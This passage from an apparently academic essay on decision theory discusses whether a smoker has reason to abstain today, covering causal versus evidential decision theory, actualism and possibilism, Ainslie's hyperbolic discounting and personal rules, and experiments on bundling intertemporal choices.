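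A more permissive version of CDT allows any decision that passes this test. Schwarz proves that, on this version, a choosable plan is also implementable in a wide range of cases where no relevant news arrives between the choices. His proof assumes, among other things, that the agent is always sure what her later self would choose after a given act now. The smoker doesn't meet that condition. She also fails the condition of stable desires, because by morning she will want the cigarette more. She might choose "abstain every day" if she could choose a whole plan today, but even Schwarz's most favourable result doesn't imply that CDT gives her a reason to carry out today's part of it.

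The philosopher Dmitri Gallow raised a harder case in the comments on Schwarz's essay. An agent picks one of three boxes, A, B or C. She may then keep it or pay $60 to exchange it for the next one, with A following C. The predictor leaves nothing in the box it expects her to end up with, $100 in the next, and a bill for $100 in the third. Suppose she picks A. If the predictor expected her to keep it, B contains $100. If it expected her to switch to B, A contains the bill. In both cases, switching leaves her $40 better off than keeping A, so CDT recommends it. She then pays $60 for an empty box, while agents who keep their first box get an empty one for free.

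Schwarz replied that keeping the box is right if the predictor can't foresee how an undecided agent will end up choosing. He agreed that CDT requires her to switch if the predictor can foresee this, and he found that case worrying. A follower of EDT keeps the box because she expects it to be empty and expects the next one to be empty too if she pays for it.

Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, also describes a dynamic choice problem in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT, and remarks that for almost any two theories, some cases favour one and some favour the other. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues that the assumptions about belief that make CDT and EDT look dynamically inconsistent do the same to every theory that satisfies two attractive postulates. If that is right, bad sequences of choices are a poor basis for deciding between CDT and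 EDT, and the smoker can't settle her question by asking which theory would help her avoid them.

### What counts as an option now

Moral philosophers have had a parallel debate about how much a person's expected failures affect what she ought to do now. The standard example comes from Holly Smith; Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter used a version of it in 1986. Professor Procrastinate is asked to comment on a student's job talk. The best outcome is that she agrees and writes the comments. If she declines, the student will find a less helpful reader. The worst outcome is that she agrees and writes nothing, which is what she would freely do if she agreed. *Prediction and Decision* treats her as a familiar example of apparent irrationality or bad faith, because she predicts that she will procrastinate even though she has strong reason to write.

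*Possibilists* think she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best series of acts she can perform. *Actualists* think she ought to decline, because what would actually happen if she declined is better than what would happen if she agreed. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) explains, the two sides can agree about everything she is able to do. They disagree about which of these things count as options in working out what she ought to do.

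The main objection to possibilism is that acting on its advice can lead to the worst outcome. Christopher Woodard gives an example in which only the agent's own interests are at stake. Smith would do best to buy a plane ticket and fly, but she is afraid of flying and would not board the plane. It is hard to believe that she should buy the ticket anyway. Possibilists can reply that she should buy it and fly, but should save her money given that she won't fly.

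The main objection to actualism is that it lets people escape obligations by having bad characters. In an extreme case, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, although he could easily kill nobody on either day. Actualism implies that he ought to kill one person today. Jackson and Pargetter soften such verdicts by making them relative to a set of options. Procrastinate ought to decline if the options are what she can do right now, but she ought to agree and write the comments if they are what she can do over the whole period. She can't do both, and critics complain that this leaves her without guidance.

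*Securitism*, which Douglas Portmore defends, takes a position between these two. It holds that a course of action is an option for an agent now if she could secure it by what she intends now. Suppose Procrastinate would write the comments if she firmly intended to today. Then she has the option of agreeing and writing them, and merely lacking the intention doesn't excuse her for declining. But if she would put the work off whatever she intended today, she ought to decline.

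An example of Smith's shows why present control might matter. Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck. She is going to change lanes illegally, without accelerating. Given that she is going to change lanes, it would be better to accelerate, because that would disrupt the traffic less. Given that she is not going to accelerate, it would be better to stay in her lane. If she followed both pieces of advice, she would accelerate into the truck. Each piece of advice mistakenly holds fixed something she controls at that moment.

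None of these views was designed for a later act that is correlated with the present one but not caused by it. Philosophers usually state them in terms of what would actually happen, whether or not the agent knows it. If the link is purely evidential, the smoker would make the same choices on later days whether she smoked or abstained today. Actualism therefore implies, as CDT does, that she ought to smoke today.

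A real agent doesn't know these facts and has to use probabilities, so the dispute between CDT and EDT arises again within actualism. Suppose that comments from Procrastinate are worth 10, declining is worth 6, and agreeing without writing anything is worth 0. She is either conscientious or lazy, with even odds. Conscientious professors agree with probability 0.9 and, if they agree, write the comments with probability 0.9. For lazy professors, both probabilities are 0.1. If she treats agreeing as evidence about her type, she expects to write the comments with probability 0.82, so agreeing is worth 8.2 and she should agree. If she holds the odds on her type fixed, the probability is 0.5, so agreeing is worth 5 and she should decline. Both calculations account for her likely failures, so actualism alone doesn't determine which she should use.

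Possibilism makes the correlation irrelevant. In the running example, the best series the smoker can perform is to smoke today and abstain on all ten later days, which is worth 9, while abstaining throughout is worth 8. So possibilism has the surprising implication that she should have one last cigarette. If tomorrow's cigarette is just as attractive when it comes and there are still plenty of days ahead, it will then imply that she should have one more. Under possibilism, she should abstain today only if a single cigarette would spoil the whole series, and in that case she should abstain even if she is almost certain to relapse tomorrow.

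Under securitism, the answer depends on what she could bring about by intending it now, so a correlation she can't exploit by forming an intention gives her no reason to abstain today. If she could secure ten smoke-free days by resolving to stop tomorrow, she should smoke today and make that resolution. If no present intention would secure them, she should treat the later days as fixed and again smoke today. She should abstain today only in cases such as one where a resolution to stop today would hold and a resolution to stop tomorrow wouldn't. But a resolution that works causes the later abstentions, so a follower of CDT could accept the same reason.

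### Rationality at a single time

One could also reject the idea that a person's choices at different times ought to fit together at all. Hedden argues in *Time-Slice Rationality* that requirements of rationality apply to an agent at a single time, and Sarah Moss has defended a similar position. On Hedden's view, what attitudes a person ought to have now does not depend directly on her attitudes at other times, and her beliefs about her own past or future attitudes should play the same role in her thinking as her beliefs about other people's attitudes.

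Hedden supports this with puzzles about personal identity. Suppose a machine scans a woman in New York, destroys her body and creates an exact duplicate in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the same person as the original. But we seem to be able to work out what each duplicate ought to believe from her evidence, without settling that question. He also argues that being rational means responding sensibly to one's own perspective, and that this perspective consists of one's present mental state.

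*Time-Slice Rationality* deals only with belief. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, applies the idea to choice. He treats the agent at a later time as a separate decision-maker who may share her earlier self's values but has different evidence. The earlier self can bind the later one if she has the means, for example by making a commitment that changes the later self's incentives. An intention alone doesn't bind the later self, and she isn't irrational if she does something else. If both selves choose well and the result is still worse than it could have been, neither has made a mistake. DiGiovanni suspects that people overestimate what their intentions achieve because they expect the benefits of a commitment while they are still free to change their minds.

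For the smoker, this view supports Schwarz's comparison of a later self with another agent, and like that comparison it is neutral between CDT and EDT. An agent who cares only about what is rational now can still count her present act as evidence of what someone else will do. The view does rule out a different argument for abstaining today, that the smoker would be irrational tomorrow if she broke a plan she made today.

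One objection is that carrying out a decision takes time. A person who decides to cross the road has to rely on that decision while she crosses, so rationality seems sometimes to require her to follow through on her earlier decision. DiGiovanni answers that usually nothing relevant changes while she crosses, so her later self has the same reasons as her earlier one, or else the intention produces the behaviour and leaves her nothing more to decide.

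This works for crossing a road but less well when the options are evenly matched. Suppose the smoker is choosing between two equally good month-long programmes for quitting. If she switches every morning, she will finish neither, although each morning's choice looks permissible on its own. A defender of the view can say that after a few days she is closer to finishing one of them, which gives her a present reason to continue with it. Early on, that reason may be too weak to outweigh a passing preference for the other programme, and then the only fault in her switching, on this view, is that she failed to foresee it.

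A less strict approach treats unity over time as something an agent can achieve in more than one way, which is the theme of Easwaran and Stern's *The Many Ways to Achieve Diachronic Unity* (2018), a chapter in Bermúdez's collection. How the smoker achieves it affects what reason she has today. If her choices are unified only because the same character produces them all, abstaining today is evidence that she will abstain later, and whether that gives her a reason to abstain depends on whether she follows EDT or CDT. If they are unified because tomorrow's smoker will treat today's decision as settled, the decision helps to cause the later abstentions, and she can count that in its favour under either theory.

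## Personal rules and the present choice as a precedent

If the smoker could count on herself to respect today's decision tomorrow, both CDT and EDT would give her a reason to decide well today. Ainslie's theory of willpower is meant to explain how people gain something close to this assurance without restricting their later options. On his account, they follow *personal rules*, which means they treat the present choice as a precedent for a class of similar choices, so that giving in once puts at risk what they hope to gain from all of them. The theory starts from the way people value delayed rewards.

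### Why preferences reverse as a reward comes near

To discount a reward is to value it less because it will come later. Economists have traditionally assumed that people discount exponentially, which means that a reward loses the same proportion of its value with each extra day of delay:

Value = amount × δ^delay

Here δ is a number between 0 and 1. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, argues that a hyperbola fits the choices of people and animals better:

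Value = amount / (1 + k × delay)

The number k measures impatience. Under this formula, a reward loses value quickly over the first few days of delay and slowly after that.

Suppose that k is 1 and the delay is in days. A person can have 30 units of reward on a certain day or 100 units three days later. Her preference depends on when she chooses:

| When she chooses | Value of the 30 | Value of the 100 |
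|---|---|---|
| Ten days ahead | 2.7 | 7.1 |
| One day ahead | 15 | 20 |
| On the day | 30 | 25 |

She prefers the larger-later reward until about seven hours before she could have the smaller-sooner one. Then she switches, although she has learned nothing new about either.

An exponential discounter never switches her preference. If she also values 100 units in three days at 25, her δ is about 0.63. The two rewards are worth 18.9 and 15.7 to her one day ahead, and 0.30 and 0.25 ten days ahead. The smaller-sooner reward is always worth a fifth more.

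A k of 1 per day makes the arithmetic easy but is extremely steep for money. *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* gives an example with a k of 0.003, at which $900 in a year is worth about $430 now, slightly less than an immediate $450. Preferences can also reverse when the smaller reward isn't immediately available. Ainslie reports that people who chose $50 after one year over $100 after three often no longer preferred the $50 when both payments were delayed by three more years. He takes this as evidence against the view that people give in to temptation only because an immediately available reward arouses them.

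### Choosing a whole series at once

Suppose the same choice between 30 and 100 comes up five times, ten days apart, and the person must settle all five today.

| Day of the choice | Value of the 30 | Value of the 100 | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 25.0 | −5.0 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 7.1 | 4.4 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| All five | 35.9 | 41.5 | 5.7 |

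She prefers the 30 when she considers today's choice alone, but she prefers waiting when she considers all five choices together, by 41.5 to 35.9, because the other four are still distant. Two choices would not be enough to change her mind, since by waiting she would lose 5.0 on the first and gain only 4.4 on the second, but three would.

Bundling the choices this way doesn't help an exponential discounter. With a δ of 0.63, the five smaller rewards are worth 30.3 in total and the five larger ones 25.2. Moving a pair of rewards ten days further away multiplies both values by the same factor, so whichever reward is worth more in one pair is worth more in every pair and in the total.

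Many economists use David Laibson's compromise between the two curves, which discounts exponentially but also multiplies the value of every reward that isn't imminent by a fixed fraction, β. Ainslie argues that bundling works poorly with this curve when the exponential part is steep. He considers four rewards of 10 units each, arriving 10, 20, 30 and 40 days from now. If the curves are set so that the first reward is worth 1 unit now, the four together are worth 2.15 under hyperbolic discounting and only 1.11 under steep exponential discounting. With ten rewards, the hyperbolic total rises to 3.08 and the exponential total stays at 1.11.

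Ainslie acknowledges that the comparison depends on how steep the discounting is. If β is 0.25 and there is no further discounting, the 100 is worth 25 today, so the person takes the 30. But in each later pair the 30 is worth 7.5 and the 100 is worth 25, so a series of two choices is enough to make her wait. He answers that people are born impatient, and that a theory of self-control has to explain how anyone acquires such a shallow curve. That is a reasonable demand, but it means that the switch distinguishes hyperbolic discounting more clearly from exponential discounting than from Laibson's curve.

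### A prisoner's dilemma between successive selves

In ordinary life nobody makes the person settle all five choices today. She can take the 30 now and plan to wait on the other four occasions. As she sees it today, the possibilities are worth:

| | Waits on all later occasions | Takes the 30 on all later occasions |
|---|---|---|
| Waits today | 41.5 | 30.9 |
| Takes the 30 today | 46.5 | 35.9 |

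This is the pattern of a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever she does later, she gains 5 by taking the 30 today, yet she does better by always waiting than by never waiting. Her selves on the next two occasions will face the same pattern, but on the last two, too few choices remain for always waiting to be worth more than never waiting. Each self wants the others to wait but has a reason not to wait itself. Ainslie describes the relation between them as limited warfare, like that between countries that compete but share an interest in avoiding nuclear war.

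Two countries can keep a truce because each can punish the other for breaking it. A later self has no reason to punish an earlier one, but Ainslie (2009), in *Recursive Self-Prediction in Self-Control and its Failure*, argues that a loss of confidence has the same effect as punishment. If a person gives in to temptation today, she will find it harder to believe next time that her waiting is part of a series she will complete. Waiting will then seem like a wasted sacrifice, and she will be more likely to give in again. On this view, a recovering alcoholic refuses a single drink because it would damage her belief that she will stay sober, and without that belief she has little reason to refuse the next one.

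Willpower therefore requires no special mental faculty. A person keeps to her rule when, at the moment of choice, the larger series of rewards she believes is at stake outweighs the reward in front of her. She can consider the temptation, review her reasons and still refuse it. Ainslie thinks his theory is better in this respect than the idea that people resist temptation by declining to reconsider their plans.

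### How strong the precedent has to be

The bundled total of 41.5 assumes that the later choices will all go the way of today's. If they are only more likely to, the formula for the value of a good act applies. By waiting today the person gives up 5. The gains from waiting on the four later occasions add up to about 10.67 at today's values. If g is the evidential gap, assumed to be the same for all four, then under EDT

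EU(wait) − EU(take) = −5 + 10.67 × g

Waiting is the better choice only if g is above about 0.47. This is a demanding condition, because waiting now must raise the chance of waiting on each later occasion by more than about 47 percentage points. In the model with two sharply different types of people, g was 0.64, which would give waiting a net advantage of 1.8. For an agent who knows nothing about her own rate of waiting and treats every rate as equally likely, g was one third, so she would take the 30.

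The link may also weaken with time. If a gap of 0.64 shrinks by a fifth before each later choice, the four later terms add only about 4.4, and she again takes the 30. This shrinkage matters because nearly two thirds of the later gain comes from the next two occasions.

A longer series makes the condition easier to meet. The gain from waiting on the nth later occasion is roughly 7/n, and the sum of such terms grows without limit, so any constant gap, however small, is enough if the series is long enough. With a gap of a third, nine later choices are enough to justify waiting. With a gap of 0.2, she needs about 40, which would take more than a year. An exponential discounter with a δ of 0.63 gains nothing from a longer series, because today she would prefer to take the smaller reward on the later occasions too.

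So hyperbolic discounting gives the person a reason to protect the later rewards, which she values more from a distance than she will close up. It doesn't determine how much today's choice reveals about her later choices or affects them. A person could discount hyperbolically, see the whole table and still reasonably take the 30, because she has learned that one good day is weak evidence about the next.

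### What the lecture-hall game models

Ainslie meant his lecture-hall game to illustrate this bargaining between selves. Each player in turn either cooperates, which earns everyone a dime, including herself, or takes a dollar for herself alone. Cooperating therefore costs her 90 cents. With 30 people still to play, she recovers that amount if her cooperating raises each one's chance of cooperating by 30 percentage points.

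Ainslie describes how such an effect could arise. Each player uses the earlier players' moves to guess what later players will do, and her own move will be the most recent when the next player chooses. If most players so far have taken the dollar, one cooperative move probably won't reverse the trend. If most have cooperated, she has reason to fear that taking the dollar will end a run of cooperation that she and the later players want to continue. Ainslie adds that knowing whether the other players are greedy or devious wouldn't help her choose, as long as they are all trying to make money, because they respond mainly to the moves they have heard.

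If a player can learn all she needs to know about how later players will choose from the moves so far, those moves screen off everyone's character, and only the causal link between her choice and theirs remains. Followers of CDT and EDT could then make the same calculation and both cooperate.

CDT and EDT can lead to different choices if the rules are changed so that players write their moves on slips of paper that nobody reads until the end. No move can then influence another, so under CDT each player takes the dollar. Under EDT, a player may cooperate if she thinks that the others reason much as she does. Her move can be evidence even about the moves of people who wrote their slips before her, since she hasn't seen them. With 60 other people in the room, a gap of 0.15 would be enough for her to cooperate.

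The smoker's position resembles the spoken game if she will remember today's cigarette and draw conclusions from it, and the game with slips if she will wake tomorrow with no memory of today. Ainslie's account relies on memory, because a later self can lose confidence only in a record she knows about. But memory is probably not the only link between today's choice and her later ones. Her character also influences all her choices, which is more like the game with slips, and she would have trouble saying how much of the gap comes from memory and how much from character.

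The game can't show how real people exercise willpower. Players have told Ainslie that they cared about how they looked to others in the room, and a move may also affect a player's image of herself as a cooperative person. He uses the game only to illustrate how the mechanism could work, not to show that it exists.

### Bratman's objection

The philosopher Michael Bratman doubted that a precedent of this kind gives a person a reason. *Faces of Intention*, Metapsychology's review of his essays, describes an example in which a pianist knows that wine with dinner will spoil his concert. He prefers to play well and isn't an alcoholic, but when the time comes he drinks the wine.

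Suppose the pianist performs every night and follows Ainslie's advice. He refuses wine tonight because refusing indicates that he will refuse on other nights. In "Planning and Temptation" (1995), Bratman objects that a choice can indicate later choices without influencing them. If drinking tonight would not lead the pianist to drink tomorrow, then refusing does nothing for tomorrow's concert and only gives him grounds to expect a good one. Someone who refuses for this reason seems to reason like a person who takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

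Holton, in *Strength of Will*, makes the same comparison by writing out what he calls Ainslie's conditionals: "If I hold out now, I will hold out in the future", and its counterpart, that if I don't hold out now, I won't later. He asks whether they give a person accurate information about herself. Taken literally, they imply a gap of 1, and few people's records support that. Most people who have tried to quit smoking have held out one day and smoked the next week, and have also smoked one day and held out afterward. But the pianist in the running example doesn't need the conditionals to be strictly true, because a gap of 0.47 would be enough. If his real gap is smaller and he refuses the wine only because he exaggerates it, his rule depends on a mistake, and he would have reason to abandon it if he looked at the evidence more carefully.

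### Newcomb's problem with oneself as the predictor

Ainslie accepts the comparison with Newcomb's problem and uses it to defend his view. He cites the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, who gave the problem to students and found that they tended to choose one box. Shafir and Tversky concluded that the students were thinking magically, as if they could put the million in the box by looking like one-boxers. Ainslie thinks the students took a kind of thinking that everyone knows, which is both diagnostic and causal, and applied it to a strange case where it doesn't belong.

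In the familiar case, the person is her own predictor. The opaque box holds everything she expects to gain over the years from resisting her greatest temptation, and the transparent box holds the pleasure of giving in this once. If she believes that she is someone who gives in, she expects no such gains, so the opaque box is empty and she has nothing to set against the temptation. If she believes that she is someone who resists, she expects those gains, so the box is full and her belief helps her to resist.

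Ainslie finds the same structure in Calvinism, which teaches that God has already decided who will be saved. Critics call it superstitious to do good in order to see a sign of one's own salvation. Ainslie replies that good deeds done for this reason may still be a sign of it. If only some people can sustain the expectation of being saved, and they do so by acting well, then this ability may be what distinguishes the saved.

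The reply answers part of Bratman's objection. If the pianist's refusal tonight strengthens a confidence that will help him refuse tomorrow, he influences tomorrow's concert, and a causalist can count that. But if his confidence rises tonight and he drinks tomorrow anyway, he doesn't get the reward he expected. A causalist can therefore count only the effect of tonight's choice on what the pianist will do, together with any pleasure he takes in the confidence.

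If the gap in the five-choice example is 0.64, but only 0.3 of it comes from the effects of confidence and memory, then waiting is better by 1.8 under EDT and worse by 1.8 under CDT. Ainslie's theory gives someone who follows CDT a reason to keep a personal rule only if the causal part of the gap is above 0.47, and Ainslie offers no measurement that would separate the causal part from the rest.

An evidentialist can answer Bratman more simply, by denying that a reason for acting has to be an influence. Ahmed's defence of EDT includes the case of Alice's bets on the past. His chapter *Self-Control and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2018) connects that theory with self-control and draws on Ainslie's earlier work on discounting. On the theory Ahmed defends, the gap is enough to give the pianist a reason, whether or not he knows where it comes from. But he does have to worry about facts that would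 screen off tonight's choice. If he has watched himself for twenty years, he may already know from his record most of what he could learn from tonight's refusal.

Robert Nozick, who published Newcomb's problem, proposed yet another way for one act to carry the weight of many. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), he suggested that a person who adopts a principle makes each act that falls under it stand for all the others. Today's cigarette then takes on some of the badness of smoking for years, even if it neither causes the later cigarettes nor predicts them. Nozick called this *symbolic utility* and added it to the two familiar quantities:

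Decision value = W₁ × causal expected utility + W₂ × evidential expected utility + W₃ × symbolic utility

The weights show how much force the agent gives each kind of consideration. In the example just given, equal weights on the causal and evidential sums would make them almost cancel, so the act's symbolic meaning would decide the choice. Many people feel this way about a first lapse. But symbols are easy to reinterpret. A smoker who wants the cigarette can tell herself that it stands for a hard day at work, and nothing in Nozick's formula rules this out.

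### What stops "just this once"

The person's best result in the table was 46.5, for taking the 30 today and waiting every time after that. Each of her later selves will see a similar advantage in making one exception and then always waiting. The economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin modelled people who expect their future selves to behave like this, and concluded that such people can protect a plan only by arranging things beforehand. Ainslie agrees that making a resolution does not by itself give it force. A tempted person who asks herself "If not now, when?" can usually answer "Next week, when conditions will be different."

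In Ainslie's view, what holds a dieter back is doubt about whether she will get away with giving in. Suppose she sees a tempting dish and guesses that she will resist it. That guess makes the benefits of the diet look more secure, so she has more to lose by eating. Then she thinks of an excuse. It might be good enough, but she might also look back on the meal later and see a lapse. The chance that she will try the excuse and fail lowers her confidence in the diet, so she now has less to lose. At this point a small consideration can tip her either way. Because each guess about what she will do changes what she has reason to do, an onlooker could not predict the outcome from a list of the rewards on offer.

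The figures for the five choices can be used to work out how good an excuse has to be to justify taking the 30. Suppose the gap is 0.64 if the person later counts today's choice as a lapse, and zero if she accepts it as an exception. If p is the probability that she will count it as a lapse, waiting is better only if 10.67 × 0.64 × p is more than 5, which requires p to be above about 0.73. So if there is a 30 per cent chance that she will later accept the excuse, taking the 30 is better than waiting.

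By accepting a weak excuse, she also gives evidence that she accepts weak excuses. "It has been a hard day" will be available on many other days, so today's choice remains a precedent for those days. If an equally good excuse will come up on half of the later occasions, and today's choice bears only on those, the later gain at stake falls from 10.67 to about 5.3. She would then need a gap of 0.94 to make waiting worthwhile. The excuse reduces the number of later choices that today's choice bears on, though not to zero, and that is usually enough for her to give in.

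Some exceptions are sound. Someone who drinks only at midnight on New Year's Eve, and knows it, learns almost nothing from that drink about what she will do in February, so the gap is close to zero and she may as well enjoy it. The difficulty is that she has to judge the exception while she wants the drink. Ainslie describes how one exception can lead to others: if New Year's Eve doesn't count, her birthday may not either, or her friend's birthday, or Saturdays.

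A rule is easier to keep when it follows a *bright line*, a boundary that nobody could mistake for another nearby. Smoking no cigarettes at all is such a boundary. A dieter has no equivalent, because she must eat something, and no particular diet looks like the only possible one. Ainslie uses this to explain why, on the figures he cites, most smokers eventually quit for good and about half of alcoholics stop, but only 5 per cent of overweight dieters keep their weight off for long. Other differences could explain much of that contrast. For example, a craving for nicotine may fade after a few months of abstinence, but hunger doesn't.

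### Who decides which choices are similar

A precedent applies to a class of cases. Today's cigarette could be classed with all future cigarettes, with cigarettes after dinner, or with every time the smoker has told herself she would do something hard. Her verdict will depend on the class, and the formula doesn't specify which class to use.

On the evidentialist view, she also can't choose how much today's choice reveals about next Saturday's. That depends on what produces her choices, whatever rule she has written down. She can be wrong about this, as she can be wrong about whether two coins have the same bias, and she can correct the mistake by looking at her record. The formula allows each later occasion its own gap, so she doesn't need to decide whether an occasion falls inside or outside a class.

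On Ainslie's theory, the smoker's own classification matters more, because her later self will act on it. If she sincerely sees all cigarettes as one class, smoking one at a party will shake her confidence at home, so the belief is partly self-fulfilling. But she can't choose the classification freely at the moment of temptation, because she has to predict how her later self will judge the cigarette. By then she will no longer want it, and she may be facing a different temptation. She is a little like a court that knows a later court may decline to follow its ruling, or may read it more broadly than it intended.

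This seems to be the weakest point in treating personal rules as a source of reasons. Whether a smoker's choice today is a precedent depends partly on whether she will later think it was. The precedent holds if she is confident that she will, but it is already weaker if she suspects that she will let herself off. Either belief can be stable, and the theory doesn't determine which one a reasonable person should start with.

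In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, Bratman (2005) describes a diner whose policy is to drink only one glass of wine with dinner, because a second spoils the evening's work. When the second glass arrives, the diner prefers to drink it just this once. Bratman asks whether the diner can rationally keep to the policy, and looks for the answer in the role that policies play in organising a life and in the regret he foresees. Bratman's argument leaves out what drinking the second glass would indicate about the diner's choices at future dinners.

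### When rules become compulsive

The more a person stakes on each choice, the less likely she is to break her rule, but the more damage a single lapse can do. Some people experience their strongest commitments as facts about their character: "I am not the kind of person who gets drunk." Ainslie observes that such beliefs influence conduct the most, and that a single failure also damages them the most. He interprets Alcoholics Anonymous's advice to admit helplessness in the same way. A drinker who thinks she can manage her drinking will make exceptions that leave her resolve less credible to her. If she instead believes that any exception leads to collapse, she will see her whole sobriety as at stake each time she is tempted to drink.

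After a lapse, a person has a motive not to notice it. If she can forget that she had a drink, or avoid counting it as a lapse, she can stay confident that she will keep her rule. She may also give up the rule in some situations to protect it in others. A smoker who has repeatedly failed to resist smoking after meals may conclude that she has to smoke then, and stop trying, so that those cigarettes no longer count against her at other times. In Ainslie's view, a symptom that looks involuntary may be the result of such a bargain.

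The opposite danger is too much control. Since the person can't be sure how she will later judge today's choice, she has a reason to keep a safe margin from anything that might look like a lapse. If she is especially afraid of her impulses, she may come to regard entering that margin as a lapse too, and then she needs a second margin around the first. In *A Selectionist View of the Ego*, Ainslie traces compulsive side effects to this habit of seeing successive choices as a prisoner's dilemma. In the 2012 paper, he also cites work by Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec on *self-signalling*, in which people get satisfaction from what their acts reveal about them. In Bodner and Prelec's model, this satisfaction can push a person towards either scrupulous self-control or giving in every time.

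A recovering drinker can maximize expected utility and still lose out because her rule is too rigid. Suppose a toast at her daughter's wedding would be worth 50 to her and do her no harm in itself, and lasting sobriety is worth 1,000. If she believes the toast would lower her chance of staying sober by 6 percentage points, she expects to lose 60 by drinking it and gain only 50, so she should refuse. If the link is causal, CDT and EDT agree. But perhaps the toast would threaten her sobriety only because she has taught herself to treat every sip as a complete failure. Given that belief, she is right to refuse, and she misses a toast that someone with a more flexible rule could have enjoyed safely. She could try to relax the rule, but while the glass is in front of her, she has no good way to tell a sensible revision from an excuse.

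## Experiments on linked choices

Ainslie's theory of personal rules makes two predictions that experimenters can test separately. The first is that people will take the larger-later reward more often when they decide a whole series of choices at once. The second is that they will also take it more often when they decide one choice at a time but see today's choice as a sign of how they will choose later. Only the second applies to the smoker, because she can't decide about all her future cigarettes today.

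### Deciding a series all at once

The psychologists Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello (2001) ran an early experiment with students. They used an auction procedure to find the smallest immediate sum of money that each student preferred to a larger sum a week later, and then offered that pair of rewards five times, a week apart. Some students expected to choose afresh each week, while others made a single choice on the first day for all five weeks. According to Ainslie, a much larger proportion of students chose the larger, later reward when they had to make a single choice. Kirby and Guastello found the same pattern with slices of pizza.

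Ainslie and John Monterosso (2003) found a similar effect in rats choosing between a little sugar water soon and more of it later. When the two options were almost equally attractive, the rats waited more often if one choice determined the next three trials. Rats presumably don't try to please the experimenter or think about their own character, so the effect doesn't seem to require either.

The students' extra patience might have come from the larger amount at stake, since five payments add up to more than one and people tend to discount large sums less steeply than small ones. Stein and Madden (2021) held the total amounts constant in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, an online study of 252 American adults. Participants chose between a total of $500 starting now and a total of $1,000 starting later, paid in one, three or nine instalments. The program adjusted the delay, which was also the interval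 between instalments, until the two options were about equally attractive.

| Instalments | Average delay at which the options were equal | Hyperbolic prediction | Exponential prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 266 days | 266 days | 266 days |
| 3 | 443 days | about 407 days | 266 days |
| 9 | 715 days | about 653 days | 266 days |

The predictions in the table come from applying each formula to the average delay for a single payment. Stein and Madden compared the hyperbolic formula with each person's choices and found no significant average error, but people varied so much that the researchers couldn't conclude that the formula was accurate. The money was imaginary. At the longest delay, the last of nine instalments would have arrived after 225 years.

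*Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* extended the method to 302 smokers, who made choices about either gains or losses of money. Deciding a series of choices together increased the weight they gave to delayed losses more than the weight they gave to delayed gains. This could matter for quitting, since much of what a smoker risks is a later loss. The systematic review *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* found four experiments on bundling, but only three had positive results.

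In most of these experiments, one choice determined the whole series, so nobody had to predict their later choices. Ainslie, Harrison and colleagues (2018), in *Do People Bundle Sequences of Choices?*, don't count this as genuine bundling, because they think people must remain free to vary their choices. They tested 230 students, who each made 70 choices between a sum of money and a larger sum 28 days later. Dice determined which choice could earn real money, and the average payment was about $71. Some students saw each choice alone. Others saw rows of two or three choices, with payments five weeks apart, and either answered each one separately or had to give the same answer across the row.

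The researchers estimated that about 30 per cent of single choices and 74 per cent of choices in a series fitted exponential discounting better than hyperbolic discounting. When students could answer separately, about as many waited for the larger sum in the near pair as in the distant one.

This is evidence of greater consistency over time, but not of greater patience, since the estimated discount rates were no lower for choices in a series. The students also gave all their answers in one sitting, so none of them had to choose again at a later date. Some may have repeated an answer across the row to save effort.

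### Suggesting that the choices are linked

Kirby and Guastello told a third group of students, who expected to choose separately each week, that their present choice was "the best indication of how you will choose every time". These students chose the larger-later reward more often than those who heard no such suggestion, but less often than those who had to make all five choices at once. Stein and Madden report that the suggestion had a statistically significant effect for pizza but not for money.

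Ainslie calls this result suggestive but hardly proof that willpower depends on self-prediction. In their later paper, Ainslie and colleagues raise two further problems. The instructions stated the hypothesis being tested as fact, so students might have guessed what the experimenters hoped to see and acted accordingly. And although the students expected to choose again in later weeks, the experimenters never asked them to, so nobody knows whether their first choices were a good indication of what they would have chosen later.

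Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues (2010), in *The relationship between addiction and reward bundling*, used a similar design with student volunteers at the University of Cape Town, half of whom smoked. The researchers told them to expect four to six paid choices, two weeks apart, and gave them four. Smokers chose to wait more often when they had to make all the choices at once, and also when the researchers only told them that their current choice was the best indication of their later ones. They also became more patient as the choices went on. Non-smokers showed neither pattern.

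Ainslie suggests that the non-smokers might already have been using such strategies, which left the smokers with more room to improve. That is possible, but it is an explanation after the fact. The smokers may have grown more patient because each patient choice strengthened their confidence in the next, or because they came to trust that the delayed money would arrive. Ainslie and colleagues also criticise how Hofmeyr and colleagues measured the students' initial preferences. The amounts on offer depended on a student's earlier answers, which can give people a reason to misreport what they want.

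### When a later choice becomes an excuse

Other experiments suggest that thinking about future choices can make people less restrained. Khan and Dhar (2007), in *Where There Is a Way, Is There a Will?*, compared people who saw a choice on its own with people who knew they would face a similar choice again. The table gives the percentages who took the tempting option.

| Participants | Tempting option | Choice on its own | Similar choice expected later |
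|---|---|---|---|
| 80 students | Lowbrow film instead of highbrow | 57.5% | 80% |
| 60 women on an MBA course | Lowbrow magazine instead of highbrow | 53% | 83% |
| 90 women students | Cookie instead of fat-free yogurt | 57% | 83% |
| 160 women students | Cookie instead of fat-free yogurt | 47.5% | 70% |
| 132 MBA students | 100 rupees now instead of 175 in two weeks | 37% | 64.5% |

The two cookie experiments also included other conditions. In the rupee experiment, the change came from people who scored high on a measure of self-control. Of these, 21 per cent took the immediate money when it was their only choice, and 64 per cent did when they expected another. People with low scores mostly took it either way.

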